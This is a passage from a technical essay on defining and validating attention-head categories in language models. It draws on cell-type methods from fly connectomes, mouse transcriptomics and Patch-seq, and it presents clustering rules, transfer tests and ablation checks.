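Some of the failures occurred because the hemibrain cuts off neurons at its edges, and the team had more success with complete neurons. (Measuring a head on too narrow a range of text could have a similar effect, because part of its behaviour would be missing.) But many of the missing types belonged to what the team calls "daisy-chains", in which type A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, but A and D are clearly different. As with the four heads above, every neuron in such a chain can have a close match in the other brain even though nobody can say where one type ends and the next begins.

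When Schlegel and colleagues clustered unmatched neurons from both brains together, neurons of one proposed type were often separated, and neurons of different types were grouped together. They conclude that most of the missing types are probably not robust to differences between individuals, but acknowledge that this is hard to prove and that closer study might still recover some.

### A definition that needs more than one brain

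In response, Schlegel and colleagues propose defining a cell type as a group of neurons, each of which is more similar to a set of neurons in a different brain than to any other neuron in its own brain. Under this definition, a difference between neurons in one brain separates them into types only if it is larger than the differences between matching neurons in separate brains.

They apply the definition as follows:

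1. Measure the similarity between all neurons from all the hemispheres (here three, two from FlyWire and one from the hemibrain).
2. Build a single tree in which the most similar neurons join first.
3. Take the smallest clusters that contain neurons from every hemisphere, in approximately equal numbers. These clusters are "balanced".
4. Review the clusters by hand.

The third step helps with the old problem of where to cut the tree. For example, each hemisphere has six neurons of a type called AOTU063. They have much the same shape, so clustering by shape gives one group. Clustering by connections gives two groups, each with the same number of neurons from each of the three hemispheres, so the team concluded that the type should be split.

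The rule depends on having complete data. Suppose a type has one neuron per hemisphere, and researchers capture a random 80% of the neurons in each of three hemispheres. The chance that all three samples include the type is 0.8³, or 51%, so its absence from one sample would be weak evidence against it. Gene-activity atlases are samples of this kind. A connectome aims to include every neuron, and Schlegel and colleagues compare this to having whole genomes when looking for matching genes in different species. Researchers can also measure every head in a trained network, but they lose this advantage when they cluster only the heads that score highest on some task.

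The team then set aside the existing types in part of the fly's navigation centre and started again. For 897 neurons from the three hemispheres, the hemibrain had 146 types and the new procedure produced 114. The new types related to the old ones in four ways:

| Relation to the hemibrain types | Share of new types |
|---|---|
| One-to-one | 44% |
| Part of one old type (split) | 11% |
| Several old types combined (merger) | 12% |
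| Parts of several old types (recombination) | 33% |

The hemibrain's makers deliberately split types when they were unsure, reasoning that others could easily merge them later. Schlegel and colleagues, some of whom took part in that earlier work, now think this wasn't worthwhile. Merging can remove an unnecessary boundary but can't move a misplaced one, and a third of the new types cut across the old boundaries. With only one brain, even experts found it hard to tell differences between types from the peculiarities of an individual. Researchers who have only one training run should therefore avoid very fine categories, even if the merge rules used within one dataset keep those categories separate.

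Adding more brains continues to change the types. For regions outside the hemibrain, the team defined about 3,200 new types from the two hemispheres of FlyWire. They could check some of these by adding the hemibrain as a third hemisphere. Of those they checked, about 70% stayed the same or needed only a simple split or merger. The figure was 84% if they ignored cases where only one neuron changed cluster.

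Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) provide a later test in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, using the first connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. They revised about 4% of FlyWire neurons. They contrast this with the earlier comparison, which required revising over 44% of cell types, and take it as a sign that the definitions are converging. They are probably right, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts neurons and the second counts types. Four per cent of FlyWire is about 5,600 neurons, and because many fly types have only one neuron per hemisphere, those revisions could affect a much larger share of its 8,453 types.

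### Comparing behaviour first and connections second

The fly researchers couldn't compare connections between brains at first, because each neuron connects to particular neurons, and those have no shared names across brains until someone matches them. So the team matched the obvious types by shape, then made a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each matched type. Each entry counts the neuron's connections to that type, so rows from different brains can be compared.

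Researchers could classify attention heads in the same order, first labelling the obvious categories from behaviour on a shared text, then recording how strongly each head draws on each category. Recording a category, such as previous-token heads, allows comparison across runs, because a position such as layer 0, head 4 doesn't identify the equivalent head in another run. These dependencies could distinguish GPT-2 small's name movers from the induction heads they depend on, which the behavioural test alone can't do.

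A few labels may be enough to start with. In *Connectivity Is All You Need*, Schwartzman, Jourdan and colleagues (2025) classified fly neurons by their connections alone. In the visual system, their method exceeded 95% accuracy with labels for 2% of the neurons. With no labels, accuracy was about 70% there and 52% for the full brain. These neuron types often have many near-identical members. Attention heads may not, so the method could need more labels in a language model. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that repeatedly refining types by their connections within one dataset can select features peculiar to the individual animal it came from.

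### MetaNeighbor: scoring how well labels transfer

Joint clustering replaces earlier labels. Sometimes researchers instead want to know how well existing labels carry over, especially if different teams have classified different networks. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, developed a method called MetaNeighbor for this purpose. It has five steps:

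1. Correlate every pair of cells across a chosen set of genes, then convert the correlations to ranks between 0 and 1.
2. Hide all the labels in one dataset.
3. For each cell i in that dataset, calculate the share of its total similarity that goes to cells labeled T in the other datasets.
4. Rank the cells in the hidden dataset by this share, and check whether those that really have the label T come out on top.
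5. Repeat with each dataset hidden in turn, and average the results.

With w_ik for the similarity between cells i and k, the share in step 3 is

vote(i) = Σ_{k labeled T} w_ik / Σ_k w_ik

The result of step 4 is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a random cell of type T ranks above a random cell of any other type, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If N cells have the label and M don't, and the highest-ranked cell has the largest rank number,

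AUROC = (sum of the N cells' ranks) / (N × M) − (N + 1) / (2M)

To apply this to heads, researchers would replace genes with measurements. Suppose the hidden network has eight heads, and the two labeled as induction heads receive the highest and third-highest votes. Counting up from the lowest vote, their ranks are 8 and 6, so the AUROC is 14/12 − 3/12, or 0.92. It is below 1 because one other head outranks one of the two induction heads.

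Crow and colleagues compared three studies that together had defined 45 subtypes of inhibitory neurons in mice. They accepted pairs of subtypes that were each other's best match, as well as pairs that scored at least 0.95. By this standard, 24 of the 45 had a match in another study, and these formed 11 groups. The method has since become a common check. For example, *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex* used a modified version to test its clusters on seven datasets.

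High scores are easy to obtain if the comparison group is too broad. Even randomly chosen sets of genes distinguished neurons from other brain cells with an average AUROC of 0.80. The same problem would be severe for heads. Suppose a model with 144 heads has four that copy tokens and four that copy words. The measurements separate these eight from the other 136 perfectly, but can't tell the two kinds apart at all. The AUROC for token-copying heads is then

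(136 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 140 = 0.986

This easily passes the 0.95 threshold, even though nothing supports the distinction between the two kinds. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* describes a stricter "one-vs-best" score, which compares the closest matching type only with the next closest. Here that score would be 0.5. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* keeps a match only if the one-vs-best score exceeds 0.7 in both directions.

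MetaNeighbor can also match several narrow types to the same broad one if one team divides a group more finely than another, as happened with a major group of mouse neurons. Its scores are too high if the labels come from the same kind of data as the test, which Crow and colleagues acknowledge was true of most of their labels. If every network has the same continuous range of heads and researchers always cut it in the middle, the labels will transfer almost perfectly, so MetaNeighbor can show that a distinction recurs but not that there is a gap between the two sides.

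### A worked example with three training runs

Suppose researchers train an eight-head model three times. They have already clustered the heads from one run, A, and proposed five categories. They now build one tree from all 24 heads. The number beside each branch in the tree below is the distance at which its members join, so lower numbers mean more similar heads. The results are invented, and the heads' numbers are only labels.

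```
1.00  all 24 heads
├─ 0.80
│  ├─ 0.12  A1 B1 C1
│  └─ 0.35
│     ├─ 0.20  A2 B2 B3
│     └─ 0.22  A3 C2 C3
└─ 0.92
   ├─ 0.55
   │  ├─ 0.15  A4 B4 C4
   │  └─ 0.18  A5 B5 C5
   └─ 0.88
      ├─ 0.40  A6 A7 A8 C6
      └─ 0.60  B6 B7 B8 C7 C8
```

| Proposed from run A | Result in the tree | Heads from A, B, C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (A1) | A1 B1 C1 | 1, 1, 1 | Accept |
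| Latest-match induction (A2) and first-match induction (A3) | A2 A3 B2 B3 C2 C3 | 2, 2, 2 | Merge |
| Punctuation (A4, A5) | A4 B4 C4 | 1, 1, 1 | Split: attends to commas |
| | A5 B5 C5 | 1, 1, 1 | Split: attends to full stops |
| Digits (A6, A7, A8) | A6 A7 A8 C6 | 3, 0, 1 | Reject |

The two induction categories merge because neither half of their branch contains heads from all three runs, so the smallest balanced cluster is the whole branch of six heads. The punctuation category splits because both of its halves are balanced. The five proposed categories have become four candidate types.

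The digit category shows that balance alone isn't enough. Its cluster has no head from run B, but the next branch up, at 0.88, has three heads from each run and would pass the rule. Some branch will always pass, because every run has the same number of heads and the whole tree is therefore perfectly balanced. Researchers also need to limit how different the members of a type can be. If artificial data without groups rarely produce branches below 0.5, they can use 0.5 as the limit. The branch at 0.88 then fails, and its nine heads stay unassigned at this level.

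Some clusters will also be balanced by chance. Three heads picked at random from the 24 have a 25% chance (8³/2,024) of including one from each run, so a single balanced trio is weak evidence. To get a null baseline for the whole result, the researchers can keep the tree fixed and shuffle the labels A, B and C among the heads. All four accepted clusters would then be perfectly balanced in only about one of every 290 shuffles. This baseline represents what would happen if the runs were independent samples from one continuous range of heads.

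More runs make each cluster much more convincing. With large networks, a random group that has as many heads as there are runs contains exactly one from each with these probabilities:

| Runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% |

The researchers should then test the four candidates on a fourth run that they didn't use to build the tree. In the fly, about 30% of the types based on two hemispheres needed more than minor changes when the team added a third, so some revision is likely here too.

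### When a category has several members

Read literally, the between-brain definition excludes some obvious types. If run A has two nearly identical induction heads, they fail the definition because each is more similar to the other than to any head in run B. Each head has to be compared with heads outside its group, which the tree does by treating each cluster as a unit.

The tree can also wrongly split such types. Suppose each of three runs has two interchangeable induction heads. The six heads belong together, but the tree will still divide them somewhere. If it divides them at random into two groups of three, there is a 40% chance that each group has one head from every run. Taking the smallest balanced clusters would then produce two types where there is only one. The probability falls to 13% with five runs and 0.6% with ten. With few runs, researchers should also require evidence of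 a gap between the halves before they split a balanced cluster.

The number of members in a category can also vary between runs. In the fly, about one type in six had different numbers of neurons on the two sides of one brain, and one in three differed between brains. Most differences were small. Types with a single neuron per side, which made up 59% of the sample, were especially consistent, with only 3% having more than one member in the other brain. Artificial networks have no inherited programme to fix these numbers, and the four small training runs that Wang and colleagues mapped had two, one, one and two induction heads. If categories had to have equal numbers in every run, induction heads, the best-established category, would not qualify.

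A better rule is to require that enough runs contain the category and to report the number of members in each run. But this rule is weaker, so it needs more runs. A random group of six heads drawn from three large networks includes at least one head from each network 74% of the time, while a random group of 15 heads drawn from ten networks does so only about 5% of the time.

A real type does not have to appear everywhere. Berg and colleagues found 262 cell types only in the male fly and 69 only in females. Requiring equal numbers from both sexes would have excluded all of them. If a category of heads appears in seven runs out of ten, researchers should record that share instead of discarding the category. A category that appears in only one run should remain a candidate until it appears in another.

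### When training runs are not independent

The two sides of a fly's brain share genes and a history, so they can match in ways that different brains don't. Schlegel and colleagues found an example in the mushroom body, a centre for learning, where one cell type was almost twice as numerous on each side of the FlyWire brain as in the hemibrain, which comes from another fly. Diet in early life can affect the number of these cells. Anyone who compared only the two sides of FlyWire would have thought the number was fixed. The team therefore recommends using at least three hemispheres and regards comparisons between different brains as the stronger test.

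A fine-tuned copy of a network is an even poorer substitute for a replicate, because it starts from the original's trained weights. If researchers cluster GPT-2 small together with a lightly fine-tuned copy, most heads will pair with their fine-tuned versions. The smallest balanced clusters could then be pairs, up to 144 of them, and nearly every head would appear to be a separate, confirmed type.

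Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured this kind of family resemblance in 67 models. They calculated each head's share of its model's total attention, weighted by how much the head writes to the residual stream. Because it isn't known which heads in different models correspond, they compared only how these shares were spread over ten levels of depth. The correlation was 0.99 between two halves of the documents within one model, but 0.37 between models with different architectures. Agreement between models was highest when one had been trained from the other.

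Researchers should therefore include only one member of each such family when they build the tree. They can classify the other members afterwards.

How far a result generalizes depends on how many of the networks tested are independent. Pinier and colleagues found a "novelty" cluster in 17 out of 17 models. If the models were independent draws, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of such models with this cluster would be 84%. But the 17 include both base and fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, as well as Phi-4 and a DeepSeek model built on Llama. Counting each of the three families (Llama, Qwen and Phi) only once would reduce the limit to 37%. The appropriate limit is somewhere in between, because models of different sizes within a family can come from separate training runs.

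### How close anyone has come

No published study appears to cluster heads or neurons from multiple training runs together and keep only the clusters that recur across runs, but several studies have done part of this.

Pinier and colleagues came closest to a full test of head categories across networks. They averaged the attention profiles in each of two clusters of heads from Llama-3.1-70B, which gave a novelty template and a repetition template, and applied both unchanged to 16 other models. They also clustered each model's heads without the templates. A cluster resembling the novelty template was among the three largest in all 17 models, and one resembling the repetition template did so in 13. This treats a category as a prediction about other models, but they clustered only the 20 heads per model that best matched human brain recordings, so the data were far from complete. The novelty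 result was also easy to get, because nearly half of all heads matched that template.

Pomerants and colleagues clustered the heads of two protein models separately and used three clusters for both, so finding three clusters in each is not evidence that the models share three types. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across several replicates before sorting them into families, so their results can't show where a family ends.

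In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied ideas from brain atlases to learned features. They grouped the features of Gemma2-2B into 270 "parcels" by how they responded to different tasks. Matched parcels in Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B had more similar activity than a random baseline, and the team describes the organization as partly conserved. They chose the number 270 by comparing scores for 10 to 300 parcels, not by what recurred across models. Clustering the features of several models together could show whether a smaller number of parcels would recur more reliably.

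The necessary data already exist for heads. Bali and colleagues trained 50 replicates of a model with eight layers of eight heads, or 3,200 heads in total. A joint tree would need about 5 million comparisons, far fewer than the nearly 10 billion that Gurnee and colleagues computed for each pair of GPT-2 medium runs. Researchers could build the tree from 25 of the replicates and test its categories on the other 25.

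## Applying categories to other sizes and architectures

Replicates share an architecture, a tokenizer and training data, so a category that recurs across them may still depend on any of the three. A safety team that wants to reuse its labels on next year's model needs stronger evidence, because that model will probably differ in all three.

The team also has to specify what it is claiming. "Successor heads are universal" could mean that every model has at least one, that they make up a similar share of heads in every model, or that they perform the same function in every model. Researchers often conflate these claims, but a category can exist in every model and still be ten times as common in one as in another.

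### Which tests survive which changes

| Change | Tests that still work | Tests that fail or need adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers and heads | Tests that score one head at a time | Layer numbers, and any result based on the highest-scoring head |
| Tokenizer | Tests on random sequences of each model's own tokens | Token-by-token comparison of attention patterns |
| Training data | Tests on random tokens | Tests on kinds of text that one model rarely saw |
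| Keys shared among heads | Attention patterns and effects on the output | Weight comparisons that treat heads as independent |
| Local attention layers | Tests at distances within the layer's window | Tests at longer distances |
| No attention heads | Neuron activations, ablation, and behavioural tests of the whole model | Every test that uses an attention pattern or a QK circuit |

Testing more heads also produces more accidental labels. A test that wrongly labels 1% of heads produces one or two false members among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but about ten in a model with 1,024. A careless cutoff will therefore make almost any category seem to exist in large models.

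In many recent models, several heads in a layer share the same W_K and W_V to save memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four heads shares one pair. Every head still has its own W_Q and W_O, and so its own attention pattern and output. But heads in the same group are alike by design, because they use identical keys and values. Four induction heads in one group are therefore weaker evidence of a recurring type than four in separate groups. Ablating the shared keys would also disable all four.

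In a local attention layer, a head can attend only to recent tokens, for example the last 1,024. The usual induction test fits inside that window, but if a test places a fact 20,000 tokens back, every head in the layer will score zero regardless of what it has learned.

Some architectures, such as Mamba, have no attention heads and carry information forward in a fixed-size state. Researchers can still test whether the whole model continues a repeated sequence. They should record the head categories as "not applicable", since "absent" would suggest that they had looked for such heads and found none.

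### Ways in which two models can correspond

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

| Correspondence | What the components have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They meet the same functional criteria |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth |
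| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two components the same, and other kinds of correspondence as additional evidence. Researchers can then say exactly how far a finding generalizes. For example, two induction heads may correspond in function and in their relation to a previous-token head, but not in position.

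Trott tested the timing and position of previous-token attention in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 stages of training, Trott ran each model on sentences from a collection of ten English stories and averaged each head's attention from each token to the one before it.

In all four sizes, the strongest head's score rose sharply after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the model had seen about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation. The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

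The evidence on timing is good but less precise than it sounds. The early checkpoints are roughly a factor of two apart, so smaller differences in timing are hard to see. The training curves of different-sized models had an average correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be strongly correlated. All the models also learned from the same data, which may set the timing.

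Larger models started earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. Following only the strongest head may explain part of this, since the largest model has 16 times as many heads to choose from as the smallest. Trott also points out that the test covers only where heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

*Start Making Sense(s)*, by Rivière and Trott, found much the same for heads that may help resolve ambiguous words. "Lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so the study measured attention from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. In nine runs of Pythia-14M, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

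The two results may partly describe the same heads, because in these phrases the informative word comes directly before the noun. To separate attention to the informative word from attention to the previous token, Rivière and Trott inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the main Pythia-14M model, one of the two candidate heads still attended to "friendly". The other switched to "of", so it was probably just a previous-token head.

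### Whether a category exists in other models

Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", are among the best examples of a named category that recurs across model families. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, defined them by a test on the weights. For a token with vector e, they computed

scores = W_U W_O W_V f(e)

where f is the first feed-forward layer and W_U is the matrix that turns a stream vector into token scores. A head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half the tokens in eight series, which include numbers up to 200, months and letters. A random guess would be right one time in seven for days and far less often for numbers, so this is a demanding criterion.

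The test is easy to apply to a new model because it needs no text or attention patterns. Its items vary with the tokenizer, though, because it can only use words and numbers that are single tokens.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but they found none in GPT-2 Large. If GPT-2 Large can continue a numbered list, it may use several heads together or a head that this test can't detect.

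Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated document and asked the model about it. A head copies a needle token if the model is generating that token and the head attends to it more than to anything else in the text. The head's score is

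retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copies) / (tokens in the needle)

They averaged this over about 600 trials per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Every model they tested from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families had retrieval heads. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which has ordinary attention heads but sends each token through only some of its feed-forward neurons.

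That model probably started from Mistral's trained weights, and several others were fine-tuned versions of a base model, so there are fewer independent cases than models. Scores for heads at the same address correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between families. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure to different training recipes. But even replicates could have a low correlation when compared by address, so the low figure isn't evidence that retrieval heads differ between families.

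Neurons can recur across even larger differences in architecture. *Rosetta Neurons* compared three networks that generate images with five that analyse them. Three of the five were convolutional networks, which have no attention heads, and the other two were transformers. The five analysed images produced by the generators, so all the networks could be compared on the same images. The researchers resized each neuron's activity map to a common grid, then correlated the maps over all images and positions. Two neurons matched if each was among the five most correlated with the other.

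Grouping near-duplicates typically left about 50 concepts shared by the networks compared, including outlines, the colour red, and body parts such as heads and hands. Such a loose matching rule could produce some accidental matches, but requiring a unit to match in several networks removes many of them. The method finds only what the networks share, so 50 concepts could be a small part of what each one represents.

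### Whether it makes up a similar share

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads made up about 3% to 6% of all heads in every model, despite large differences in size. The more recent *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found less uniform results. It used almost the same criterion but applied it separately each time the model generated a token. The percentages below are shares of all the model's heads.

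| Model | Heads | Average number retrieving at one step | Retrieving at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13 (1.3%) | 238 (23%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 10 (1.4%) | 149 (22%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20 (1.8%) | 415 (36%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6 (0.4%) | 172 (11%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6 (0.8%) | 176 (23%) |

Under either definition, the share varies by a factor of three or more between models. The number of heads that retrieve at least once can only grow as researchers test more text, so it isn't a fixed property of a model.

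Lin and colleagues argue that no fixed list captures these heads, even a long one. They measured the overlap between the heads active at each step and a fixed list by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap was 0.35 with a list of the top 20 heads and only 0.12 with the top 100. But with 13 heads active, the overlap with a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13, even if all 13 are on it. An overlap of 0.12 implies that about 12 of the 13 were on the list. A fixed category of about 100 heads would therefore work well for this model, as long as nobody assumes that all its members are active at once.

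For neurons, there is direct evidence that the share changes with size. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between language models of similar size from different families. The number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many matches, so the matched share would fall to between a third and a half of its former value. Untrained networks showed no such trend, so the trend doesn't come simply from having more candidates to match.

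Their explanation is that more features have their own neuron in larger networks, but the number of features that share neurons grows even faster. The matched neurons also became more specialised with size, increasingly in areas such as code and mathematics. These results cover all neurons that have a counterpart, so a particular family of neurons could still keep a constant share.

Researchers can't compare shares at all with a percentile cutoff, because it fixes the share in advance.

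### Whether its members do the same work

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues examined whether heads with the same name have the same role in different models. They traced the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was the "John and Mary" task, in which name mover heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.

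Every model from 160 million parameters up used a similar overall method for this task. At each of three steps, heads of the expected types generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect, and for more than 70% at the final step. These shares stayed fairly steady during training, even when individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Later, the main successor head lost that behaviour just as another head acquired it. Further training can therefore make a head's label inaccurate.

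Some roles differed, however. Copy-suppression heads reduce the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small this lowers the probability of the correct name, but in Pythia the same mechanism mostly suppresses the wrong name and so improves performance. Pythia-160M also did not use duplicate-token heads, though the larger models did.

Circuits in larger models tended to contain more components, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads perform the same role. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. With only about six model sizes, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the trend is significant for only one task. All the models also come from one family trained on the same data.

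Heads in a larger model can fit a category better but individually matter less, as with the heads for ambiguous words. Several heads in Pythia-410M attended to the informative word even when it was further away or a different part of speech, while those in Pythia-14M mostly did not. Yet ablating the chosen heads reduced performance about 30 times as much in Pythia-14M. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Pythia-14M has only 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, so each head is a much smaller part of the larger model. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function.

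Successor heads also differ between models. Gould and colleagues tried them on Roman numerals, which the original test did not include. Many succeeded, including those in all the Pythia models tried, but the one in the original Llama-7B did poorly. In ordinary text, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms, and succession accounted for only 38% of the reduction in prediction error that the head provided. Its label is correct but incomplete, and a successor head in another model may combine succession with different tasks.

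### Transferring labels to a new model

Researchers can apply existing categories to a new model as follows:

1. Write down the test, the texts and the rule for setting the cutoff before examining the new model. Confirm that the test finds the known members in the original model.
2. Check which tests the new architecture allows, and mark the heads that can't take a given test.
3. Set the cutoff using a null baseline measured in the new model.
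4. Score every head in every layer that allows the test. Repeat with new samples of text, and report how often each head passes.
5. Record each category as present, uncertain, absent or not testable. Record groups of similar heads that fit no category as possible new ones.

For induction heads, the null baseline can come from sequences of 100 random tokens whose second half doesn't repeat the first. The researcher measures attention to the same positions as in the real test, 49 tokens back. A head that always attends 49 tokens back will score the same with and without repetition, so subtracting the baseline brings its score to zero and correctly excludes it.

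To set the cutoff, the researcher runs this baseline 1,000 times with new sequences, each time recording the largest amount by which any head exceeds its own average. The cutoff is the 95th percentile of these values. The chance of labelling even one head by accident is then about 5%, whether the model has 144 heads or 10,000. With enough text, though, even a very weak tendency will exceed the cutoff, so the rule should also include a minimum score, fixed in advance.

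A researcher can report a category as absent from a new model only if the test would have found it. To check this, the researcher should run the same code on a model known to contain the category, and also check whether the new model shows the behaviour associated with that category at all. For example, if the new model continues repeated sequences but no head passes the induction test, the researcher should record "no single head found" rather than "absent".

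If a classifier can't assign heads to a new category, it will give every head the closest existing label, however poor the fit, and a new model will then seem to contain no new types of head.

Here is an invented example for a model with 1,024 heads, half of them in local layers with a window of 1,024 tokens.

| Test | Result | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 24 heads pass in at least 95 of 100 samples of text, and 6 pass in 50 to 94 | Present (24 heads), uncertain (6 heads) |
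| Succession | The best head scores 0.22, and the criterion is 0.5. The same code finds the known head in Pythia-1.4B | Absent |
| Retrieval from 8,000 tokens back | 19 of the 512 heads outside the local layers pass | Present (19 heads), not testable (512 heads) |
| No existing test | 12 heads attend from closing to opening quotation marks | Possible new category |

The 19 retrieval heads are 3.7% of the heads the test could be run on but 1.9% of all heads, so the researcher should report both figures. The 12 quotation-mark heads should keep a temporary label until someone finds similar heads in a model from another family. The researcher would also need interventions in the new model to determine whether any of these heads have the same function as the heads they are named after.

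## Checking categories by intervention

When a head in a new model passes a category's test, the evidence for the label is the same behaviour that defined the category. As with clusters, researchers also need evidence that wasn't used in the definition. Biologists get such evidence by measuring the same cells in several ways. Researchers who study a network can also remove or replace a component and see what changes.

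### What Patch-seq showed about cell types

Researchers use Patch-seq to collect three kinds of evidence from one neuron. They attach a fine glass pipette to the cell in a slice of living brain tissue, inject current and record the electrical response. While they record, a dye spreads from the pipette through the cell and later reveals its shape. Finally, they draw out the cell's contents and sequence the RNA to see which genes were active.

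In *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells* (2020), Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues applied this to 4,270 inhibitory neurons from the mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the shapes of 517. They assigned the cells to types already defined by gene activity alone, then trained classifiers to predict those assignments from the other evidence.

| What the classifier predicted | Evidence it used | Accuracy |
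|---|---|---|
| Gene-defined subclass | Electrical behaviour | Over 90% |
| Gene-defined type | Electrical behaviour | About 61% |
| Gene-defined type | Shape | About 40% |
| Gene-defined type | Both | 62% |
| Combined type | Both | About 78% |

The gene-defined types rarely matched one to one with clusters based on shape and electrical behaviour. Gouwens and colleagues therefore defined 28 combined types on which all three kinds of evidence largely agree. The 78% for these combined types is weaker evidence than the 61% for the gene-defined types. The classifier had only 22 categories to choose from instead of 38, and the electrical and shape data had helped to define them, whereas the electrical data had no part in defining the gene-defined types.

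Neighbouring cell types in the motor cortex often shade into one another. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020) measured how gradual the differences are. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, differences in gene activity had a correlation of 0.60 with differences in electrical behaviour, so the fine distinctions were real but gradual. Scala and colleagues compare the classification to a banana tree, whose leaves are few and big, and contrast it with an olive tree, which has lots of little leaves.

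A second kind of evidence can also correct individual labels. *Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* used mice bred to visibly label one subclass of inhibitory neurons, those that express the gene for somatostatin. Three labelled cells fired rapidly, as a different subclass does. Their RNA matched that subclass and contained no somatostatin transcripts.

For heads, researchers can define categories by attention patterns and then test how well the OV circuit or the effects of ablation predict those categories. The results for cells suggest that broad categories will agree well across these measures and fine ones less well. Patch-seq can't show what a brain would lose without a particular cell, but in a network it is easy to remove a component and measure the effect.

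### Four tests

Researchers should run the tests in this order, because each is harder to carry out than the one before.

| Test | Result that supports the category | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new text | Members act, and stay inactive, where the definition implies | Members mostly do something else |
| Ablate one member | Harm mainly on text where the category's job matters | Equal harm on unrelated text |
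| Ablate the whole category | More of the predicted harm than from matched random sets | No more harm than from random sets |
| Swap in a counterpart | The function survives, or changes as predicted | No better than swapping in an unrelated component |

For the first test, researchers write down which tokens a head should attend to, which tokens it should make more or less likely, and where it should do nothing. They then check these predictions on kinds of text they didn't use to define the category. If an AI system writes the predictions, it shouldn't already have access to the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can list heads in a well-known GPT-2 circuit along with their published roles, so an AI agent that appears to rediscover those roles may only be repeating them from its training data.

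If ablating a single member does no harm, the result is inconclusive, because other heads may do the same job. Ablating the whole category is a fairer test, but it needs a control, since removing any 20 heads does some damage. For their control, Sabry and Belz removed random heads, matching the number of induction heads removed from each layer. Researchers should draw many random sets, because a few can't give a small p-value.

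Random heads are an easy control to beat, because many do little on any given text. A stricter control uses the heads with the largest outputs in the same layers. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) made both comparisons on a scale where 2 is perfect. Their chosen heads scored 1.4 to 1.9. The heads with the largest outputs scored 0.45 to 0.61, and random heads scored 0.07 to 0.13 on a slightly different version of the scale.

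A swap within one network is ordinary patching between two prompts, but a swap between training runs is harder because the residual streams have different axes. Attention patterns can still be swapped directly, because their rows and columns are tokens. Researchers could run both networks on the same text and replace a head's attention pattern with its counterpart's, keeping the head's own OV circuit. Swapping a whole head would first require a translation between the two residual streams, fitted on other text, and if the swap failed, the translation might be the cause.

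The same tests work for neurons. The random neurons should come from the same layers as the category's members and be active about as often, since removing a neuron that is almost never active has little effect. Swapping neurons is easier than swapping heads because a neuron's activation is a single number per token and only needs rescaling.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task. Given the prompt "hot, cold; big, small; fast", such a head might carry something like "give the opposite".

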